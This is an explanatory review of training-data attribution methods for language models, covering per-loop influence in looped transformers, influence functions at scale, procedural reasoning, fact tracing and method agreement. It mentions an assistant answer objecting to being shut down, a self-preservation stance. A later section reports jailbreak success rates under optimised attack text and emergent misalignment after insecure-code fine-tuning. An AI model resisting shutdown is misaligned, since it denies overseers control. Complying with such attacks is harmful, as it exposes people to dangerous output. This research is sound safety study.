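For example, let F multiply its input by a single parameter θ, with h₀ = 1 and two loops, so that the output is θ². At θ = 2 the output is 4, and if the target is 3, the error is 1. The first copy of θ multiplies h₀ = 1, and the second loop doubles its effect, so φ₁ = 2. The second copy multiplies h₁ = 2, so φ₂ = 2. Their sum, 4, is the derivative of half the squared error with respect to θ.

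Step-decomposed influence replaces the query's gradient in TracIn with its part for one loop:

scoreₜ(z, q) = sum over checkpoints i of ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · φₜ(q, θᵢ)

The scores for all loops add up exactly to the TracIn score for the block. Suppose a training example has the gradient (1, 0), and the query's gradient has the parts (4, 0) from the first loop and (−4, 3) from the second. With a learning rate of 1, the loop scores are 4 and −4, so the TracIn score is 0.

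The zero is correct to first order, because a training step on z changes the block in both loops and the two effects on the query loss cancel. No training step can change the first loop without also changing the second. The separate scores show how the zero arises, but they don't give a better estimate of what the example contributed to the output.

We can split the training example's gradient in the same way. For example, its two loops might contribute (3, 1) and (−2, −1), which add up to (1, 0). We then get a score for each pair of loops.

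| | Query, loop 1 | Query, loop 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, loop 1 | 12 | −9 | 3 |
| Training example, loop 2 | −8 | 5 | −3 |
| Sum | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The bottom row shows where in the query's computation the training example has an effect, and the right column shows which part of the training computation the effect comes from. Kaissis and colleagues mainly use the bottom row.

They chose TracIn over influence functions partly because they saw no equally clear way to split an influence function by loop. With a fixed inverse Hessian, the score can still be split this way because it is linear in the query's gradient. But the Hessian contains interactions between loops, just as K-FAC's curvature contains interactions between token positions, so the separate scores would be harder to interpret.

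### Storing a gradient for every loop

Each φₜ is as large as the whole block, and there is one for every text, loop and checkpoint, so Kaissis and colleagues compress them during the backward pass. CountSketch, the basic method, gives each entry of a vector a random sign and adds it to one of m totals chosen at random. TensorSketch does the same for a matrix δaᵀ, but works directly from compressed versions of δ and a, without building the matrix.

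The compressed dot product equals the true dot product on average, and its variance is at most (4/m² + 6/m) times the product of the squared lengths of the two gradients. At m = 2,048, the typical error is at most about 5.4% of the product of the lengths. On a GPT-type model with 135 million parameters and 32 loops, the measured error was 3.9% for the per-loop scores and 2.2% for TracIn. Compression also increased the number of texts that one graphics processor could process at a time from 4 to 40.

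These percentages give the total error as a share of the total size of all the scores in a batch of random token sequences. Those scores include each text's score for itself, which is usually large. For a weak connection between two different texts, the error could be a much larger share of the score.

### Parity, Sudoku and school mathematics

Kaissis and colleagues trained a looped transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The training strings had up to 21 bits, but the model also solved every 40-bit test string. For the string 0101…, the scores for successive loops rose and fell in a four-loop cycle, and the model's internal state moved between four clusters in the same cycle. The researchers then replaced the output layer with a table that assigns an answer to each cluster. This gave the right answer for all alternating strings and for about 93%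 of the ordinary 40-bit test strings.

If the model processes one bit per loop, we would expect a period of four. As we read 0101…, the count of 1s so far is even, odd, odd, even, and then the pattern repeats. The scores pointed the researchers towards this mechanism, but the model's confidence in the right answer showed the same period, and measuring confidence takes no training data.

Next they trained a model on the easiest 80% of a set of Sudoku puzzles and tested it on the hardest 20%. More loops helped most on the puzzles with the most blanks. (The gains level off at about 64 loops according to the paper's text, but at about 32 according to a figure caption.) They added up the absolute scores of all training puzzles at each loop and found that the total fell more slowly for harder test puzzles. They conclude that later loops remain relevant for longer on hard puzzles.

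As a share of the total, however, the difference is tiny. For easy training puzzles, loops 17 to 32 account for 24.0% of the absolute scores on the easier test puzzles and 24.3% on the hardest ones. For hard training puzzles, the shares are 24.9% and 25.3%. The differences are statistically significant but too small to explain why hard puzzles benefit so much more from extra loops.

Kaissis and colleagues measure memorisation by a training puzzle's influence on its own loss, which was also about twice as large for hard puzzles. Puzzles with more influence on themselves tended to have more influence on the test puzzles too, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The researchers interpret this as a link between memorisation and generalisation. Gradient length could produce the same pattern, since a long gradient raises both its dot product with itself and its dot products with the test gradients.

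The largest trained model was a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, which the researchers tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its training used four loops on average and sent gradients back through only the last four, but for the analysis the researchers sent them back through every loop. The last loop usually accounted for at least half of the influence of GSM8K training examples, with progressively less from each earlier loop. This held for runs of 2 to 16 loops.

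Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model may keep an internal count of its loops and use it to identify the last ones. A simpler explanation is that each loop weakens the effect of any change made before it. If each loop halves that effect, the last loop gets about half of the total influence, the one before it a quarter and the one before that an eighth, whatever the number of loops. This doesn't require a counter, only that the model's internal state converges to an answer and depends less on its starting point with each loop. Such convergence would also explain why accuracy stopped improving after four loops.

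The per-loop scores have limits beyond the usual ones of TracIn. If training backpropagates through only the last few loops, scores computed the same way are zero for all earlier loops, even if those loops matter for the answer. When the number of loops varies, the tenth loop may have a different function in one example than in another.

Kaissis and colleagues warn that the scores don't show that removing or reweighting an example would change the model's behaviour in a particular way. They didn't retrain a model without the high-scoring examples. Removing the Sudoku puzzles with the highest scores at late loops and retraining would test whether the scores reflect causes. If they do, accuracy should fall more when the model runs for 32 loops than for 8, and more than it would after removing random puzzles of the same difficulty.

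## Studies of large trained models

Researchers cannot repeatedly pretrain a large language model to test attribution scores, so they rely mostly on reading the training passages that score highest. They choose some of the model's outputs as queries, score a large amount of its training text for each query, and look for patterns in the top passages.

Reading the ranked passages can turn up patterns that nobody thought to test for, but there is usually no list of correct answers to compare the rankings with. Even if the scores are good, a ranking can mislead because a word-based filter dropped important passages before scoring, or because the calculation left out some of the model's layers. Readers can also usually find a connection between a passage and a query if they expect one.

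### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The queries included simple facts, school mathematics, code and answers from an early version of Anthropic's chat assistant. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the researchers scored only pretraining text, using the pretrained models.

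Computing a gradient for every passage in the corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers scored only a subset. For some searches, they used a variant of BM25 to pick the 10,000 passages that shared the most words with the query. This filter misses influential passages that share few words with the query, and it may also explain differences between two queries' results. For other searches, they compressed the query gradients so that dozens fit in memory, then scored random passages for all the queries in one pass. They estimated that for most queries, 5 million random passages would include ten as influential as the filter's top ten, and they scanned at least 10 million for most of their results. That is a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages.

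The clearest pattern was that the top passages' connection to the query became more abstract as the models grew. One query was a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. A top passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit about the clips that secure an elevator. For the largest model, the top two were a worked trigonometry problem and a calculation of how many friends people have on average. In another query, the assistant objected to being shut down. The smallest model's top passages shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", while the largest model's included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer doesn't want its crew to leave. For queries about simple facts, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

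The researchers did not always show the highest-scoring passages. Some seemed irrelevant, and in these a few tokens usually accounted for nearly all the influence. They therefore split each passage's score by token and computed

√(sum of the squared token scores) / (sum of their absolute values)

They skipped passages where this ratio was above 2/3. The ratio is 1 when all the influence comes from one token, 0.71 when it is split equally between two, and 0.58 when it is split equally among three, so the rule mainly removes passages whose influence comes from one or two tokens. For the clips problem, they skipped five such passages for the smallest model. They don't know whether these are errors or real influence. The rule makes the rankings look more coherent than they are, but it probably didn't create the trend with model size, since it also removes the most superficial matches from the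 small model's results.

A test with translated queries depends less on the reader's judgement, because nobody has to decide whether a passage looks relevant. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for each query, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same passages against the translations. The test covered only two queries, but in the smallest model the passages had almost no influence on the translations, and their influence grew with model size.

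The scores cover only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treat attention as fixed. In the largest model, influence was on average spread evenly across the layers, but it was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics and code. Ranking passages by the middle third of the layers alone gave top passages that shared the query's theme, while ranking by the upper or lower third favoured passages that shared its words. Scoring only the last few layers, as some methods do to save computation, could therefore make a model seem to depend more on word overlap than it does.

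They also argued from the size of the scores that the assistant's typical answers are not copies of a few training passages. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage would raise the completion's log-probability by 1. For eight queries on the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. As a check, they used six famous passages as queries, and the top results always contained the exact text, which shows that the method can find obvious copying. But the top passage for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* quoted the line in full and scored only 0.009, so a low score doesn't rule out memorisation.

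"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its estimates on models of up to 810 million parameters. It compared them with the proximal Bregman response, which measures how the finished model would respond if a training example were given slightly more weight. EK-FAC estimates matched this response more closely than plain gradient dot products did. This result supports the approximation, but it can't show that the top-ranked passages shaped the model during pretraining, because the study did not retrain any language model without them.

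### Sensitivity to word order

The researchers noticed that the top passages for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" always mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they wrote sentences about an invented country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. They didn't need to train the model on these sentences, because influence functions can score text that was never in the training set.

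Sentences that gave the office before the name had high influence on a query in the same order, even when reworded, and much more than sentences that gave the name first. Deleting the office from these reversed sentences did not change their influence, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order had the same effect in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one passage with English sentences followed by their translations scored 0.116. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

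The proposed explanation is that a model's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the words it is about to predict. A training step on "Zorald Pfaff was the first president" changes how the lower layers represent the name, but to answer the query, the upper layers must produce the name. The researchers caution that their scores describe small changes to a finished model. Full training might still teach a model to connect the two orders, but they did not test this by training on the sentences.

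### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach to test whether models solve simple mathematics problems by retrieving answers. The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation. The researchers scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, drawn evenly from all of pretraining with no word filter.

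A larger Cohere model then searched the top 500 documents for the answers, and the researchers checked its matches by hand. For reasoning questions, they counted an answer as present if the result of every step appeared, even in separate documents. They also searched part of the remaining sample. The last two rows of the table cover all the documents they found that contained a factual answer or the result of a single reasoning step.

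| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Documents with a factual answer that ranked in the top 0.02% | 35 of 73 | 15 of 17 |
| Documents with one reasoning step that ranked in the top 0.02% | 9 of 43 | 4 of 7 |

(The 7.4% corresponds to two questions, which would be 5% of 40.)

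The first two rows overstate the contrast. A complete answer to a reasoning question must include the result of every step, so the sample is less likely to contain one. For the 7B model, the researchers found complete answers to only three reasoning questions, and two of the three were in the top 500. The last two rows account for this better because they count only documents known to exist. They show a contrast in the same direction, but it is smaller and the numbers are low.

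The correlations between questions are stronger evidence. Documents that scored high for one slope question tended to score high for other slope questions with different numbers. Scores for different factual questions showed little such correlation. A document of practice problems on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the 7B model and for all 20 on the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers.

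The questions within a task also look alike, which could produce the same correlations. The researchers therefore wrote control questions that look similar but need no calculation, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. The control questions mostly showed no correlation. However, some of the correlation between real questions seemed to come from the layout of the reasoning steps. This calls for caution because Kim and colleagues found that answer format can dominate gradients in fine-tuning.

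Code was common among the most influential documents for reasoning, and material from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange was ten times as common among them as in the sample. But the most harmful documents showed a similar pattern. This suggests that code can strongly help or harm mathematical reasoning, not that adding code would help.

The main limitation, which Ruis and colleagues acknowledge, is that their random sample of 5 million documents may leave out rare ones that the models depend on. They consider this unlikely because the documents they did find are so relevant and the tasks are so simple. They also scored only the feed-forward layers, although some reasoning may depend on attention. Finally, they took the query gradients from fine-tuned models but the document gradients from the base models, and ignored the fine-tuning data.

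They did test removal, but on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and trained again, with five runs for each method. Accuracy was 0.57 after random removal, 0.43 after removing the examples ranked highest by a single-checkpoint version of TracIn, and 0.38 after removing those ranked highest by EK-FAC. EK-FAC can therefore find examples that affect the accuracy of a model this size. No one has yet tested whether a model pretrained without the slope documents would be worse at slopes.

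### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues avoided sampling by pretraining their own models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 160 billion tokens of web text for two epochs. TrackStar scored all 365 million passages for each query without a word filter, so only a low score could keep a passage out of the top of a ranking.

"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares TrackStar with BM25, using facts as queries. BM25 found more passages that state the fact. But when the model was trained for one more step on a retrieved passage (the tail-patch test), TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more.

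Both results can hold because a passage can state a fact without making the model more likely to produce it, and can make the model more likely to produce a fact without stating it. For the query "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", BM25 gives a high score to "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" because it contains the same words and BM25 ignores their order. But "Warsaw" comes before "Poland" in that sentence, and if the word-order results above are right, training on it does little to make "Warsaw" more likely after "The capital of Poland is". A sentence about "the Polish government in Warsaw" doesn't state the fact, but training on it makes the city's name more likely after a mention of Poland. A well-known fact may also appear thousands of times in the training data, so that one more statement of it has almost no effect.

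BM25 is therefore the better choice for finding a source for the model's claim. TrackStar's advantage in changing predictions is harder to interpret, because the tail-patch test favours gradient methods and measures only a passage's effect at the end of training. Chang and colleagues did not pretrain a model without the passages. They found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as the models became larger and trained on more text.

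### Tracing unsafe behaviour to fine-tuning data

By 2026, *LoRIF* had extended gradient attribution to a model with 70 billion parameters. This shows that the computation is possible at that size, but not that the scores are accurate.

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can make a model easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) simplified *LoRIF* to look for the examples responsible and filter them out, then retrained models to test the filter. They dropped the curvature correction and computed gradients only for the last four blocks of layers. This let them process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning set, in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

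They ranked the examples by how closely their gradients matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers, removed the top 20% and fine-tuned four models on the rest, with three seeds each. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker added text optimised to make the model comply. The "unsafe minus safe" row uses an earlier contrastive method, which subtracts the score for safe answers to the same requests.

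| 20% of the data removed | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Rated least safe by a language model | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Unsafe minus safe | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| Closest to unsafe answers | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The reduction of up to 22% that the paper highlights is relative; for Qwen, the attack's success rate fell by about 11 percentage points. The filter also gave the lowest success rates for a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several messages, and it had little effect on most tests of ability. The researchers retrained the models and compared the results with random removal, so this is good evidence that the removed examples, as a group, made the models less safe.

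Here the plain query worked better than the contrastive one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast, because Reddy and colleagues compared each example with many clusters of unsafe answers, while the contrastive method uses a single average for each side. Also, a safe answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which is far from a minimal correction.

However, the plain query may have led the filter to remove useful data. The filter removed 39% and 41% of two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour, including some short refusals. An unsafe answer and a refusal can concern the same request, and a plain score doesn't cancel what they share. When the researchers removed 40% of the data instead of 20%, the success rate for Llama 3.2 rose back to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filtering. This may be because they removed too much of the data that supports safety.

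Reddy and colleagues then looked for patterns in the examples the filter had removed. Program crashes, simple requests to write a function, and arithmetic word problems were all more common than expected. The researchers call these patterns only suggestive. Nobody has retrained a model after removing only the examples with crashes, so the filter may be detecting something else that tends to occur alongside them.

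They chose the last four blocks by testing how well a mathematics question's similarity to the training data predicted whether the model would learn to answer it. The area under the ROC curve was 0.684 with four blocks and 0.65 with two, and using six or eight added little. Neither figure is high, and the best layers for mathematics may not be the best for safety. All the gradients came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model that was not one of the four they fine-tuned. The filter is useful because it transfers to other models, but it doesn't explain how any particular model learned an unsafe answer.

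A second experiment shows how much results can depend on the choice of model. Reddy and colleagues studied two models, with 32 billion and 24 billion parameters, that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code (emergent misalignment). They measured how often an insecure example's gradient was closer than a matched secure example's to the gradients of the model's harmful answers; chance would give a rate of 0.5.

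| Model that supplies the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The connection between the insecure code and the harmful answers is clear in Mistral and appears only after fine-tuning. It is weak in Qwen, and it reverses when the harmful answers come from Mistral. The insecure code is the known cause in both models, so an investigator with only Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers would have blamed the secure code.

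### How far the methods agree

In their November 2026 comparison, Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between attribution methods of different kinds. On the same 1,000 random documents, the rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with those from separate text-embedding models. This hardly changed with the model or its size. When nobody can retrain a model, it is therefore hard to confirm the results of one kind of method with another.

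They also tested how well the methods agree on which of two documents ranks higher. For each query, they fitted a simple classifier to predict one method's ranking of the pair from the difference between the documents' scores under another method. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used word overlap and the other used text embeddings.

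Gradient scores with and without a curvature correction had a negligible average rank correlation, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the correction changes the scores but preserves information about which document matters more. However, their classifier can learn a negative weight, so it also does well when one method reverses the other's order. If two methods rank the documents identically for one query and in opposite orders for another, the average correlation is 0, but the classifier is right every time for both queries. An accuracy of 75% on a single query corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the correction roughly reverses the ranking for some queries, so someone reading only the top documents would see very different lists.

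Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, but their results are relevant to pre-filtering. They recommend that anyone who narrows down candidates with a fast method before applying a slower one should choose two methods of the same kind. Filtering by shared words before computing influence functions, as in some of the Anthropic experiments, goes against this advice. But a filter only has to keep the few most influential passages out of millions, and agreement on 1,000 random documents is a weak test of whether it does. A more direct test would score a large random sample without a filter and count how many of the top passages the filter would have kept.
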